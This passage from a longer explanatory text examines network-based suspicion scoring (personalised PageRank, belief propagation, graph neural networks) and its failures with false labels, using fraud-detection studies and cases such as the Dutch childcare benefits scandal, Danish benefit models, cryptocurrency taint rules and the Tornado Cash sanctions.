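An imaginary walker starts at Ana and moves through the network. At each step, the walker follows a randomly chosen tie with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to Ana. A person's score is the share of time the walker spends with them. In symbols, **r** = 0.85 *W***r** + 0.15 **s**, where **r** holds the scores, *W* splits each person's score equally among their ties, and **s** marks the seeds. Computer scientists also call this personalised PageRank, after the web-page ranking method it comes from.

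On the line of four people, the random walk gives Ana a score of 0.30, Ben 0.36, Cara 0.24 and Dan 0.10. Ben has two ties and Ana has one, so the walker passes through him more often and he scores higher, even though Ana is the only known offender.

Banks usually feed such a score into a larger model. In *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection*, Azarm, Acar and van Zeelt (2024) started with a model that used six facts about each payment at the Dutch bank ING. Adding a score whose walks restarted at accounts with past fraud raised the model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.76. A bank with millions of payments to rank might still want this modest gain.

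### Belief propagation

Belief propagation tries to compute actual probabilities. Someone first has to supply a table *H* that gives how strongly one person's class (offender or not) goes with each class in a neighbour. Each person *s* then sends each neighbour *t* a "message" about which class *t* probably belongs to. Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues (2014), in *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation*, write the two steps as follows, leaving aside a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

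message from *s* to *t* about class *i* = Σⱼ *H*(*j*, *i*) × *e*ₛ(*j*) × (product of the messages about *j* that *s* received from everyone except *t*)

belief that *s* is in class *i* = *e*ₛ(*i*) × (product of all the messages about *i* that *s* received)

The term *e*ₛ is the system's estimate for *s* before it considers any ties. Suppose *H* gives a 0.8 chance that two neighbours are in the same class, and everyone but Ana starts at 50%. Ben's probability of being an offender is then 0.80. Cara's is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Dan's is 0.61. These figures look alarming mainly because the 50% start is far above the base rate of almost any offence.

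### One equation behind three methods

Koutra and colleagues proved that random walk with restart, belief propagation and semi-supervised learning, the family to which neighbour averaging belongs, all lead to a similar matrix problem. For belief propagation this holds for a simplified version in which sums replace the products. The common form is roughly

**f** = **s** + *cM***f**, which gives **f** = (*I* − *cM*)⁻¹**s** = **s** + *cM***s** + *c*²*M*²**s** + …

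where **f** holds the final scores, **s** is the evidence that comes directly from labels, *M* is the table of ties scaled in some way, *I* is the identity matrix and *c* sets how much suspicion survives a hop. Each further term in the sum adds suspicion that has travelled one more hop. The methods differ in how they scale the ties and in what they put in **s**.

The sum includes routes that double back. Under the halved average, 0.25 of Ben's 0.27 comes directly from Ana, and the other 0.02 is his own score returning to him from Cara. Because **s** appears in every term, choosing a different method from these families does little to reduce the effect of a false seed.

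### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network passes along a list of numbers about each person instead of one score. The list starts with facts such as age, past claims or account history. At each layer the network averages the lists of a person and their neighbours, multiplies the result by a table of weights *W*, and applies a simple function σ, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

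new list for *v* = σ(*W* × average of the current lists of *v* and *v*'s neighbours)

After three layers, Ben's list contains information from three hops away, and a final formula turns the list into a score. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the available labels, so a false label can train the model on the wrong pattern. If the lists include neighbours' records, the false label can also make people connected to the mislabelled person look worse.

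### What happens when the seeds are wrong

Sofus Macskassy and Foster Provost of New York University tested this directly in 2005. They used 11 artificial networks, each with about 1,000 to 17,000 people, generated by a simulator that the US Department of Defense had commissioned to test systems for finding terrorists. The simulator recorded who was truly malicious, information that no real agency has.

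The system scored each person by averaging their neighbours' scores, weighted by the number of recorded interactions. People labelled malicious kept a score of 1, and everyone else started at 0.01. The system ran for 100 rounds, each changing the scores a little less than the one before. It then requested more data on the 50 highest-scoring people it had not yet looked up and scored everyone again, repeating both steps up to 25 times. In eight of the networks, some or most of the initial labels were false.

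| Share of seed labels that were false | Networks | Malicious share of the whole network | Truly malicious among the final top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 16–29% | 100, 100, 100 |
| 6–27% | 4 | 11–48% | 99, 84, 84, 34 |
| 65–77% | 4 | 27–31% | 18, 5, 4, 1 |

With up to about a quarter of the labels false, the AUC still reached about 0.8 once the system had gathered more data. With more than 65% false, the ranking was worse than chance. A random sample of 100 people from those four networks would have included about 29 malicious ones, while the system's top 100 contained between 1 and 18. In three of the four networks, reversing the ranking would have worked well. The falsely labelled people were innocent and mostly knew other innocent people, so the system raised innocent people's scores.

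In the middle group, the network with 34 malicious people in its top 100 had a respectable AUC, but 28% of everyone in that network was malicious, so the top of the list was barely better than a random draw.

The ranking tolerated about a quarter of its labels being false in the simulation, but it may not do so on real data. Malicious people in the simulation communicated as much as others but with far fewer people, which made their ties to one another unusually heavy and easy to follow. At least 11% of each population was malicious, a higher share than any real counterterrorism agency will encounter. The data labeled no one innocent, and in the four worst networks everyone in the starting data was labeled malicious. The simulation tested no false-label rates between 27% and 65%, so the rate at which the ranking fails is unknown. California's auditors rejected 13 in 100 CalGang listings,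 which would fall within the range the ranking tolerated, but only if the other 87 were all correct.

Macskassy and Provost also tried giving each person a starting score based on individual information. In eight of the 11 networks, these scores made no visible difference, even when the information separated malicious from innocent people almost perfectly, because the scores coming in from the labels overwrote them. If Ben had a starting score that marked him as almost certainly innocent, a system built this way could still rank him by Ana's label.

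### Evidence that echoes round loops

Belief propagation gives exact answers only when the network has no loops. When Ben sends Cara a message, he leaves out what Cara told him, so she doesn't receive her own evidence back. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) explains that this precaution fails in longer loops, where the same information returns by another route and the algorithm counts it again.

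Suppose Ben, Cara and Dan all know one another, and Ana knows only Ben. With the same 0.8 table and 50% starting beliefs, the correct probability that Ben is an offender is still 0.80, because the only evidence about Cara and Dan came through him. But belief propagation passes suspicion of Ben to Cara, on to Dan and back to Ben, and settles at 0.88 for him. His odds rise from 4:1 to about 7:1 with no new evidence. Cara's probability comes out at 0.80 when it should be 0.74.

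Real social networks are full of such triangles, since people introduce their friends to each other. The error is also uneven, because someone from a close family or a small neighbourhood gets a higher score than someone who has the same tie to an offender but whose friends don't know each other. According to Gatterbauer and colleagues, many researchers have nonetheless found the method very accurate in practice on networks with loops, although it may never converge.

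Their linear version does settle, under conditions they can state exactly. It adds an "echo cancellation" term that subtracts the part of a score that goes to a neighbour and straight back. *Factorized Graph Representations for Semi-Supervised Learning from Sparse Data* (2020) reports extensive simulations in which this term never gave consistently better results. The term also doesn't remove echoes from triangles.

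A stricter remedy from Gatterbauer and colleagues is single-pass belief propagation, which uses each tie at most once and moves only outwards from the nearest labelled people. In the example, it ignores the tie between Cara and Dan and gives Ben the correct 0.80. It gives Cara 0.68, now slightly too low. The drawback is that a person's score depends only on the nearest labels. If Dan carries a false label and Cara is one hop from him, evidence about people two hops from her can't correct the error. The method's labels matched those of the linear version more than 98.6% of the time, which makes it a good shortcut but doesn't show whether either version is right.

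Another approach is to combine evidence only along independent routes. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes a system for trust between users that requires this, and points out that researchers had no clear definition of when two pieces of evidence are independent. For example, if three friends of Ben repeat a rumour about him that they all heard from the same officer, their reports count as one route, even though they look like three.

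### Scores driven by the number of ties

Ben outscored Ana in the random walk only because he knew more people. Dividing each score by the person's number of ties corrects the ranking in that example, giving Ana 0.30, Ben 0.18, Cara 0.12 and Dan 0.10. But it would also lower the score of a fraudster who has many ties because he runs a busy shop.

Belief propagation has a related fault. Eswaran, Günnemann and Faloutsos, in *The Power of Certainty*, show that its result depends on the difference between the numbers of neighbours in each class, though most people would expect it to depend on the ratio. With the 0.8 table, each offender among a person's neighbours multiplies that person's odds of being an offender by 4, and each innocent neighbour divides them by 4. A shopkeeper with 103 offenders and 100 innocent people as customers therefore gets the same odds, 64 to 1, as a recluse who knows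 only three people, all of them offenders.

Eswaran and colleagues pass counts of evidence instead of bare probabilities. The shopkeeper's customers then add up to 103 against 100, or about 51%, and the method also records how much evidence supports that figure. A well-supported belief influences its neighbours more than a vague one. On real data, the method matched or beat belief propagation. However, it does not check the stated certainty of each label, so an officer's confident mistake spreads further than a hesitant one. It also needs the 100 innocent customers to appear in the data as innocent, and a police database would probably contain only the 103.

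### When neighbours differ

Repeated averaging across the layers of a graph neural network can leave everyone in a connected group with nearly the same list of numbers, a problem known as over-smoothing. The plain average that took Ben, Cara and Dan to 1 is the extreme case. Over-smoothing matters most when the linked people are different, such as a fraudster and the victims, or a drug dealer and a sister who works as a nurse.

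Some newer networks add each person's original facts back in at every layer, so that the neighbours' facts don't outweigh them. This keeps the nurse distinguishable from her brother only if the system holds facts about her beyond her name and her tie to him.

Another remedy is to tell the algorithm that certain ties join unlike people. Pandit, Chau and colleagues (2007), in *NetProbe*, did this for online auctions. They had found that fraudsters avoid trading with each other, because an auction site that catches one could then close all the accounts. Instead they trade with accomplices, who also do ordinary business with honest users and so build up good ratings. The table for belief propagation has three classes:

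| If a neighbour is | Chance of being a fraudster | Chance of being an accomplice | Chance of being honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| An accomplice | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Honest | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

The researchers chose these numbers by hand to match the pattern. The algorithm initially gives an honest collector who often buys from a fraudster a 90% chance of being an accomplice, based on that tie alone. The same table also applies to every tie in the network, whether the two users traded once or a hundred times.

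### Early successes

Propagation had some of its first successes with auction accounts, company ledgers and software. Pandit and colleagues tested NetProbe on artificial networks planted with the pattern it was built to find, groups of fraudsters and accomplices. It found nearly all of them, and more than 90% of the accounts it flagged were ones the researchers had planted. On a 2007 network of 66,130 eBay users, it flagged all ten fraudsters whom the researchers had confirmed by hand. Nobody knew which other users were fraudsters, so the test could not show how many honest users it flagged. As a rough check, the team compared how often recent feedback was negative. The rate was 2.6% for users flagged as fraudsters and 1.6% for those classed as honest, a small difference in the expected direction.

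*SNARE* (2009) used belief propagation to find misstated accounts in a company's general ledger. The accounts it flagged contained up to 6.5 times as many misstatements as a random selection would, more than twice the improvement from the standard rule of thumb. Gatterbauer and colleagues also list malware detection among the successful uses of belief propagation, and they describe distinguishing fake from real accounts on a social network as a typical problem for it.

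These figures are old and the methods have since changed, but people in these settings can still check whether a label is correct. An accountant can reopen a ledger entry, and an engineer can run a suspicious file on an isolated machine, so they discover false labels. Wrongly blocking a file also does not lead police to stop people because of whom they know.

### Recent tests on fraud

Graph neural networks have since become the standard research tool, but on real fraud data they don't reliably beat a model that ignores the network. *Inductive inference of gradient-boosted decision trees on graphs for insurance fraud detection* (Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) compared three graph neural networks with a decision-tree model that used no network data and with the paper's own extension of that model, using records from the insurer Allianz on about three million companies and the people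 who run them. The extension adds the facts about neighbours alongside the person's own instead of averaging them.

| Model | AUC for companies | AUC for administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, no ties | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Decision trees with neighbours' facts | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Graph neural network (HinSAGE) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Graph neural network (HAN) | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Graph neural network (HGT) | 0.74 | 0.69 |

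Only one of the six neural-network results beats the model without ties, and the difference is just 0.01. The researchers suspect over-smoothing in two of the neural networks. Ties helped more with administrators, for whom the insurer had only an age band and a gender. In Chicago, too, facts about associates were useful mainly when the model had no data on a person's own arrests.

The labels came from cases that Allianz had investigated, and more than half of the labelled companies in the later period were fraudulent, so the scores may do worse on customers nobody has had reason to suspect. Adding the network also made the model slightly worse on a second dataset, of US healthcare providers, although Vandervorst and colleagues argue that it can only help. Precision averaged over all thresholds fell from 0.67 to 0.65. That network was far smaller than the company network but had more large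 hubs, and the model took 13 times as long to train on it because the number of paths through hubs grows so fast.

*FinFraudBench* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, August 2026) reports better results for neural networks, provided they treat different kinds of tie separately. The benchmark represents two public datasets of card and bank transactions as networks of customers, cards, merchants, categories and places. On the card data, a model without ties had an AUC of 0.88. A basic graph network that treated all ties alike had an AUC of 0.82, and at its chosen threshold it caught only 8% of the frauds, against 52% for the model without ties. HGT, which learns separate weights for each kind of tie, had an AUC of 0.92 and caught 67%. On the larger bank dataset, the basic network had a slightly higher AUC than the model without ties, 0.95 against 0.94, and HGT reached 0.97.

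HGT was among the best models here, but on the Allianz companies it did worse than using no network. The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Chen and colleagues also tested on samples in which half the transactions were fraudulent, although the true shares were 0.5% and 0.15%. The results allow a fair comparison of models, but they don't show how many honest customers a bank would flag.

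Fraudsters can deliberately connect to ordinary users so that their neighbours in the network are unlike them. To counter this, *Grad* (2025) generates new ties designed to connect only people of the same class, and reports a 7.47% improvement in AUC on a large WeChat Pay dataset where such camouflage was common. A customer flagged because of one of these ties could fairly object that the model generated it.

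### Can the network find its own wrong labels?

The network through which false labels spread might also help detect them. *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) scores each label by how much it conflicts with the labels of people nearby in the network. It treats the labels that conflict most as probable errors and replaces them based on the predictions for neighbours. This beat competing methods on standard test datasets.

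Looking for conflicts between linked people's labels suits mistakes scattered at random, such as a mistyped name. In a gang database, mistakes cluster because one person's label helps to justify the next. If an officer has wrongly listed Ana, Ben and Cara, their labels match, so no conflict appears. A correct label on an offender whose friends are all innocent would be the most likely to look wrong.

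*DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) starts with a small set of labels known to be right instead of relying on the neighbours. It estimates how each doubtful label affects the model's predictions for that set and changes the labels that make those predictions worse. A bank could build such a set by investigating a few hundred accounts thoroughly. For gang membership or terrorist sympathies, it is hard to see where the correct labels would come from.

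*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025), a wider comparison, found that models stay more stable under false labels when they prioritise a person's own features over a simple average of the neighbours' features. It also found that systematic labelling errors are especially hard to handle, particularly those made by language models. An agency that used a language model to label its seeds would therefore add the kind of error these methods handle worst.

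### Eleven million companies

The largest recent test, *No Data Is Not No Risk* (Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano, 2026), studied corporate misconduct in a network of 11.4 million companies and funds joined by 14.1 million ownership and investment ties. RepRisk, a risk-data firm where two of the researchers work, had a database of reported incidents for 297,642 of them. The researchers used data through 2024 to predict which companies would have an incident on record in 2025, and about 9% did.

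Hubs connected most of the network. Two hops from companies with recorded incidents reached 22.5% of the unlabelled companies, and three hops reached 92.4%. Without the 230 hubs that had at least 1,000 neighbours each, three hops reached only 26.4%, and no number of hops reached more than 28.5%. A rule that gave some suspicion to every company within three hops would therefore cover nearly the whole network, mostly because of 230 funds and holding companies. The hubs were kept in the network, but the model sampled at most 100 neighbours of each.

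The precision figures below use a threshold low enough to flag a tenth of the companies that had an incident in 2025. "Lift" is the incident rate among the top-ranked tenth of companies divided by the overall rate.

| Method | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 9% | 1.0 |
| Seven facts about the company, no ties | 14% | 1.6 |
| Number of neighbours | 22% | 2.4 |
| Label propagation (a form of neighbour averaging) | 34% | 3.4 |
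| Graph neural network, all ties alike | 38% | 3.1 |
| Graph neural network, kinds of tie kept apart | 53% | 3.5 |

The neural network was clearly better at the very top of the list, but over the whole top tenth it barely improved on label propagation, a much older and simpler method. Counting neighbours alone beat the model that used only facts about the company, possibly because well-connected companies are larger and journalists write about them more. The data cover only reported incidents, so any of these methods could partly be predicting press coverage. The model without ties used only seven facts about each company, and a richer one would have been a harder test.

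The study's most useful idea for other fields is its treatment of companies with no recorded incident. Label propagation treated them all as innocent by starting them at 0. Iwata and colleagues trained their network on the assumption that at least 12% of companies carried real risk, recorded or not. Training normally penalises the network for giving an unlabelled company a high score. They reduced that penalty by the amount they expected hidden offenders among those companies to cause. Precision rose from 46% to 53%. The correction assumes that known offenders resemble hidden ones, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold because press coverage is uneven. It would not hold for police data either, because the offenders police know about depend on where they patrol.

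Ties still helped predict incidents at companies that had none before 2024. When these companies were ranked on both their own facts and their ties, the top tenth had an incident rate of 8% in 2025, which was 2.4 times the usual rate. The remaining 92% of that tenth had no incident on record that year.

The kind of tie mattered more than the number of ties. Removing the 1.6 million ties between parent companies and their current subsidiaries reduced the lift by 0.52, while removing almost eight million ties between funds and their sponsors reduced it by 0.13. Misconduct at a parent company or its subsidiary is a good reason to look at the other because the parent can give the subsidiary orders, but Ana has no such control over Ben.

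## Fraud detection through shared households, devices and money

No register lists which people know each other, so banks, insurers and benefit agencies infer ties from things people share, such as an address, a phone or an employer. A shared item can reveal that one person is using several names, but it can also link relatives or strangers.

| Shared item | Fraud it can reveal | Innocent people who also share it |
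|---|---|---|
| Home address | One person claiming benefits under several names | Families, hostel residents, successive tenants |
| Device | One phone used to open dozens of accounts | A couple with one tablet, library users, the buyer of a second-hand phone |
| Network address | Many accounts run from one room | Everyone in a hall of residence or on a café's wifi |
| Payee | "Customers" whose money all ends up in one account | A landlord's tenants, parents who use one childcare provider |
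| Employer | Invented jobs that support loan applications | Everyone who works at a real firm |

Some frauds leave a trace in shared addresses. *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, describes a gang that collected housing and healthcare allowances using false addresses. Counting the claimants at each address is a sensible way to look for this, because thirty tenants of one home rarely all apply in the same month.

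Households are harder to score because people who live together share so much. If Ben lives with Ana, a system that adds points for a shared address, internet connection, landlord and tablet counts their living together four times.

### One fraudster on a shared network address

An IP address is the number a website uses to recognise an internet connection. People in the same building usually share one through a router, and mobile companies often put many customers behind a single address.

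Suppose Ana has an account with an online lender and opens three more in false names from her home address, where Ben also has an account. The lender discovers that one of Ana's accounts is fraudulent and flags the other four accounts at that address. Three are Ana's and one is Ben's, so the rule has a precision of 75%.

Now suppose Ana does the same thing in a hall of residence where 396 other students each have an account. The rule flags all 399 accounts. Three are Ana's, and if one student in 200 commits this kind of fraud, about two of the others are also fraudulent. So about five of the flagged accounts, or 1.3%, are fraudulent, and about 394 honest students come under suspicion. If the lender had picked students at random, about 0.5% would have been fraudulent.

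The lender can reduce the damage by giving a tie less weight the more accounts share it, as analysts must for hubs in phone records. It should also check when each person used the internet address, because providers reassign addresses and Ben may have Ana's old one. Neither step helps Ben if he does share a flat with Ana. In that case, the lender needs evidence that separates the two of them, such as proof that each account belongs to a real person.

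### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In the Netherlands, officials treated hundreds of parents as suspects because they had used the same childminding agency. The state pays working parents an allowance towards childcare. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report for the National Ombudsman, explains that parents who use a childminder pay an agency, which then pays the childminder. Every client is therefore linked to the agency by payments, but the clients may not know one another.

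After the false-address fraud, the tax authority set up a team to catch people who organise fraud on a large scale. One of its early cases, CAF 11, concerned a childminding agency. According to *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), a report by the government advisory committee Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, inspectors visited 16 childminders and went through the files of about ten parents. They had real grounds for concern, because they found no children at most of the homes and some timesheets claimed hours for 29 February in a non-leap year.

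An official then ordered checks on all the agency's clients. The case grew to 302 parents and 790 yearly allowances for 2012 to 2014, although the inspectors had seen the files of only about 3% of those parents. The committee concluded that the parents were under suspicion only because officials were checking them as part of CAF 11, not because of anything they had done. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, 235 parents used the agency in 2014, and the tax authority stopped the allowances of all 235. Other official counts differ slightly.

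In July 2014 the tax authority told parents that their payments would stop and asked them to prove their entitlement. It had already recorded the stop in its computer system. Many parents could no longer afford childcare, and the agency's director said about half had left the agency by November.

Officials then checked the parents' papers, assuming that something had to be wrong. If the first reader found no fault, a senior colleague checked the file again, but nobody rechecked files in which the first reader had found one. Officials also did not ask for missing documents, because they feared that parents would fabricate them.

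Officials left only ten of 292 allowances for 2013 unchanged. This 97% rate of changes was weak evidence for the suspicion, because the rules made almost any parent vulnerable. A missing signature or a partly unpaid bill could cost a family the whole year's allowance, and the courts accepted this until October 2019. To learn whether the agency's clients were worse than other parents, officials would have had to check clients of other agencies just as strictly. An internal evaluation in 2016 found no pattern in the reasons for refusal, though an organised fraud would be expected to produce one.

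Some of the faults were more serious than paperwork errors. In some families the childminder had paid the money back, and in others the bills had never been paid. The advisory committee accepted that not every parent in the case was a victim. But of the 471 objections parents filed, the tax authority decided 235 at least partly in the parent's favour or revised its decision anyway. In 156 of those cases the parent still owed money, on average €5,233. After all objections and appeals, the tax authority was still reclaiming €2.9 million. Half of the objections took more than 420 days to decide.

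After consulting fiscal investigators and prosecutors, officials concluded that the agency had not committed fraud, and in February 2015 they closed its file without criminal action. By then they had cut or cancelled most of the parents' allowances. No procedure removed the suspicion that officials had passed from the agency, the seed in this case, to the parents.

The label also affected parents outside the original investigation. The tax authority put about a third of them on lists that triggered manual review of any new application. In 36 cases it recorded "intent or gross negligence", which barred the parent from an income-based repayment plan. Officials could infer intent or gross negligence from missing information that they had chosen not to request.

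Senior officials knew that innocent parents would suffer. In 2015 they described the approach as "80% wrong/20% right" and noted that they should raise the dilemma with politicians. According to the Tweede Kamer's official print of the inquiry report, the ratio was an assumption unsupported by any figures. Even if the ratio had been accurate, about 60 of the 302 parents would have been innocent, and the system gave them almost no way to show it.

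People often confuse this case with a separate tax authority model that used nationality. That model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and selected risky ones for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality between March 2016 and October 2018 was discriminatory. The parents in CAF 11 came under suspicion in 2014, when an official filled in an order form covering one agency's clients, so removing nationality from the model would not have protected them.

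#### The remedy so far

The National Ombudsman recommended apologies and compensation in 2017, and in 2019 the advisory committee proposed a scheme for the CAF 11 parents. The government later extended compensation to parents in other investigations and to those harmed by the harsh rules themselves. It has recognised more than 42,000 parents as victims, according to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. Many of them may have had no tie to a suspected agency, so that number is not a count of people harmed by association.

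About 60% of recognised parents received the minimum of €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. The state had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). Officials had assessed nearly all applications by then, but claims for further damage continue.

### Denmark's household models

Udbetaling Danmark, the public authority that pays most of Denmark's benefits, uses software to look for suspicious households. It merges government records on millions of residents. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) reports that the data cover benefit recipients, their relatives and other members of their households. The data include family relationships, changes of address, citizenship, place of birth, income, health and education.

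Machine-learning models search these records and produce a list of people to investigate, which the authority calls a "wonderlist". In 2019 the authority reportedly used about 60 models. Being listed leads to an investigation but does not by itself stop a payment, so a wrong entry should do less harm than the Dutch letters did. The investigation can still be intrusive, and Amnesty describes the stress and anxiety of people who live under constant checks.

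Looking at households makes sense here because a parent who claims a single-parent allowance while living with a partner is breaking the rule. The household tie is the fact in dispute, not just indirect evidence of it. But the models have to infer from records who lives as a couple, and Amnesty objects that they look for "unusual" household and family patterns. A grandmother who shares a flat with three generations, or a husband who works in another city, can look unusual without having broken any rule. Such arrangements are also more common in some migrant communities, so mistakes are likely to affect those communities more.

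Amnesty considers it likely that the system is social scoring of the kind the EU's AI Act prohibits, but Udbetaling Danmark rejected that assessment. The prohibition took effect in February 2025 and does not cover every fraud model. Amnesty's evidence is strongest on how much data the authority collects about people who never applied for anything. Amnesty also criticizes a lack of openness about statistics and technical audits. Without a count of how many flagged people had broken a rule, outsiders cannot calculate the models' precision.

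### How taint passes from one payment to the next

Connections between cryptocurrency payments are easy to see because the payments are recorded on a public ledger that anyone can read. The ledger shows which address (roughly an account number) paid which other address, but usually not who controls either. When a thief steals coins, analysts can mark them as tainted and follow the taint from payment to payment. They must then decide how to assign the taint when stolen and clean coins mix.

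Suppose Ana's address receives 3 stolen coins and then 7 clean ones. She pays Ben 4 coins for a bicycle. Analysts could apply any of three rules to the payment:

- **All or nothing.** Any stolen coin taints everything it mixes with, so all 4 of Ben's coins are tainted.
- **Proportional.** Ana's balance was 30% stolen, so 30% of Ben's payment, or 1.2 coins, is tainted.
- **First in, first out.** The coins that arrived first leave first, so Ben gets the 3 stolen coins and 1 clean one.

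Ben already had 16 clean coins of his own. He now has 20 and pays Cara 5.

| Rule | Tainted coins in Ben's payment from Ana | Tainted coins in Cara's payment from Ben | Tainted coins in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 4 | 5 | 26 |
| Proportional | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| First in, first out | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, 3 stolen coins become 26 tainted ones after two payments. The rule eventually marks almost everybody who trades, much as the plain neighbour average gave everyone a score of 1. But it makes laundering difficult, because mixing coins never removes the taint.

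The proportional rule keeps the total at 3 but spreads it more and more thinly. A trading platform therefore needs a cutoff, because almost every busy address will eventually hold a trace of stolen coins. A platform with a 10% cutoff would accept Cara's coins, which are 6% tainted. A patient thief can also get below that cutoff by mixing stolen coins with enough clean ones.

First in, first out also keeps the total at 3 and concentrates the taint, which helps a victim who wants particular coins back. English courts have used the rule to trace money through bank accounts since Clayton's Case in 1816. But the result depends on the order in which the coins arrived. If Ana had received the clean coins first, all 4 of Ben's would have been clean, even though he would have sold the same bicycle to the same person.

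The three rules are bookkeeping conventions for allocating a loss or a mark among coins. They don't estimate the chance that Ben knew about the theft, so an investigator would be wrong to treat "100% tainted" as evidence about him.

### Payments that nobody asked for

Ben agreed to sell a bicycle, but on most cryptocurrency networks a stranger can create a tie to him without his consent, because he cannot refuse a payment.

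On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service used by both criminals and people who wanted privacy. Anyone could deposit ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and have it paid out to any address. The service pooled the deposits, which made the money hard to follow. Within days, more than 600 wallets, many belonging to well-known people, had each received 0.1 ether through it, worth less than $200. TRM Labs, which sells screening data to cryptocurrency businesses, presumed that the senders were protesting against the sanctions.

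Many trading platforms blocked any address that had dealt with a sanctioned one. The rule had caused few problems before, since people who pay a sanctioned person have usually chosen to, but now it locked out recipients who had done nothing. TRM Labs, whose product had just contributed to the problem, points out that it only supplies data and that each platform sets its own thresholds. This is accurate, but the company also has an interest in saying it.

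TRM's screening distinguishes between addresses that belong to a sanctioned party, those that have traded directly with one, and those connected to one through several hops. A platform that acted only on ownership would not have blocked any of the 600 recipients. Platforms could also ignore small sums, or payments from before the sanctions began. The date filter protects people who used Tornado Cash when it was legal, but it doesn't help the recipients, whose payments arrived afterwards. A minimum sum would have protected them, though launderers can split a large payment into small ones. The direction of the payment is more informative than its size or date, because people control only the payments they send.

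Platforms corrected their screening and let recipients back in, but they had reason to be cautious. Under US law, a company can face civil penalties for dealing with a sanctioned party even if it had no way of knowing, while locking out an innocent customer carries no comparable penalty. TRM Labs said it could not dismiss suspected unsolicited payments without clearer guidance, because doing so might put its customers at risk.

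In September 2022, the Treasury said that its rules technically applied to people who had received unsolicited payments, but that it would not prioritise pursuing them for late reports if they had no other link to sanctions. This guidance reassured recipients, but the Treasury did not explain how platforms could recognise an unsolicited payment.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because it can block only property, and the service's unchangeable programs, which nobody owns, are not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The payments are still on the ledger, and a company that had saved only each payment and its date could apply the new rule immediately, while one that had saved a label such as "exposed to a sanctioned address" would have to find and recalculate it.

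### Fraudsters who add honest ties

On many websites, accounts can freely link to honest ones, so fraudsters can exploit the same weakness through camouflage, as some did on WeChat Pay. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (Hooi, Shin and colleagues, 2017) studies this among sellers of fake followers and fake reviews. A seller uses many accounts to follow paying customers. To look normal, the accounts also follow singers, actors and random strangers. NetProbe, the auction-fraud system, does not account for such camouflage.

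The paper's algorithm, FRAUDAR, relies on something the seller cannot avoid. To deliver thousands of follows, the fake accounts must create an unusually dense block of ties to the customers. FRAUDAR therefore scores groups instead of individuals:

score of a group = (suspicion of its members + suspicion of the ties inside it) ÷ number of members

The formula does not include ties that lead out of the group, so the score of a group made up of fake accounts and their customers will not fall even if each fake account follows a thousand honest people.

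Camouflage could still cause honest people to be flagged. Suppose 10 fake accounts each follow the same 10 customers, who have no other followers. The group has 20 members and 100 ties, so if every tie counts as 1, its score is 100/20, or 5. Now suppose the fake accounts also follow the same 10 celebrities. Including the celebrities raises the score to 200/30, or about 6.7, so an algorithm looking for the highest-scoring group would flag them too.

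FRAUDAR prevents this by giving a tie less weight if it points to a popular account. One version of the weight is 1 ÷ ln(*d* + 5), where *d* is the account's number of followers and ln is the natural logarithm. Following a customer with 10 followers then counts as 0.37, and following a celebrity with a million counts as 0.07.

| Group | Score if all ties count as 1 | Score with FRAUDAR's weights |
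|---|---|---|
| Fakes and customers | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Fakes, customers and celebrities | 6.7 | 1.5 |

With the weights, the smaller group scores higher and the celebrities drop out. The weight depends on how popular the followed account is, not on how many accounts the follower follows, because fake accounts could otherwise dilute their own ties by following more people.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the account that contributes least to the total suspicion until none are left. It keeps the highest-scoring group found along the way, which is guaranteed to score at least half as high as the best possible group. This guarantee also lets Hooi and colleagues calculate how many fake ties a seller can add before the algorithm must detect them, even if the seller knows exactly how it works.

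On a 2009 Twitter network with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts in which 68% of possible follows existed. Most of the detected accounts had posted tweets showing that they used follower-buying services, compared with almost none in two control groups. This is good evidence that the block was mostly fraudulent, though such tweets are easiest to find for sellers who advertise openly.

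Density does not prove fraud. Thirty pupils who all follow one another also form a dense block, and the formula distinguishes them from a set of fake accounts only by the suspicion someone has already assigned to the members and their ties. Small frauds can also stay below the level at which the algorithm is guaranteed to detect them.

Some of the accounts in a fraudulent block may belong to victims. Sellers often hijack the accounts of real people, whose ordinary friendships then help hide the fraud. If a seller has taken over Ben's account, FRAUDAR can correctly identify it as part of the fraud even though Ben knows nothing about it. The website should lock the account and help him recover it rather than ban him.

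The same caution applies to the apparent customers of fake-follower services. Hooi and colleagues assume that accounts with fake followers paid for them, which is usually a fair guess. But Ana could buy 5,000 fake followers for Ben to get him banned, much as someone sent celebrities money through Tornado Cash. Identifying Ana as the buyer would require evidence of the payment, since the follows would show only that someone had paid.

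## Setting a threshold when offenders are rare

FRAUDAR returns one suspicious group, but most systems give everyone a score, and someone has to choose the score at which to act. A lower threshold catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. When offenders are rare, almost everyone flagged can be innocent, even if the system flags only a very small share of innocent people.
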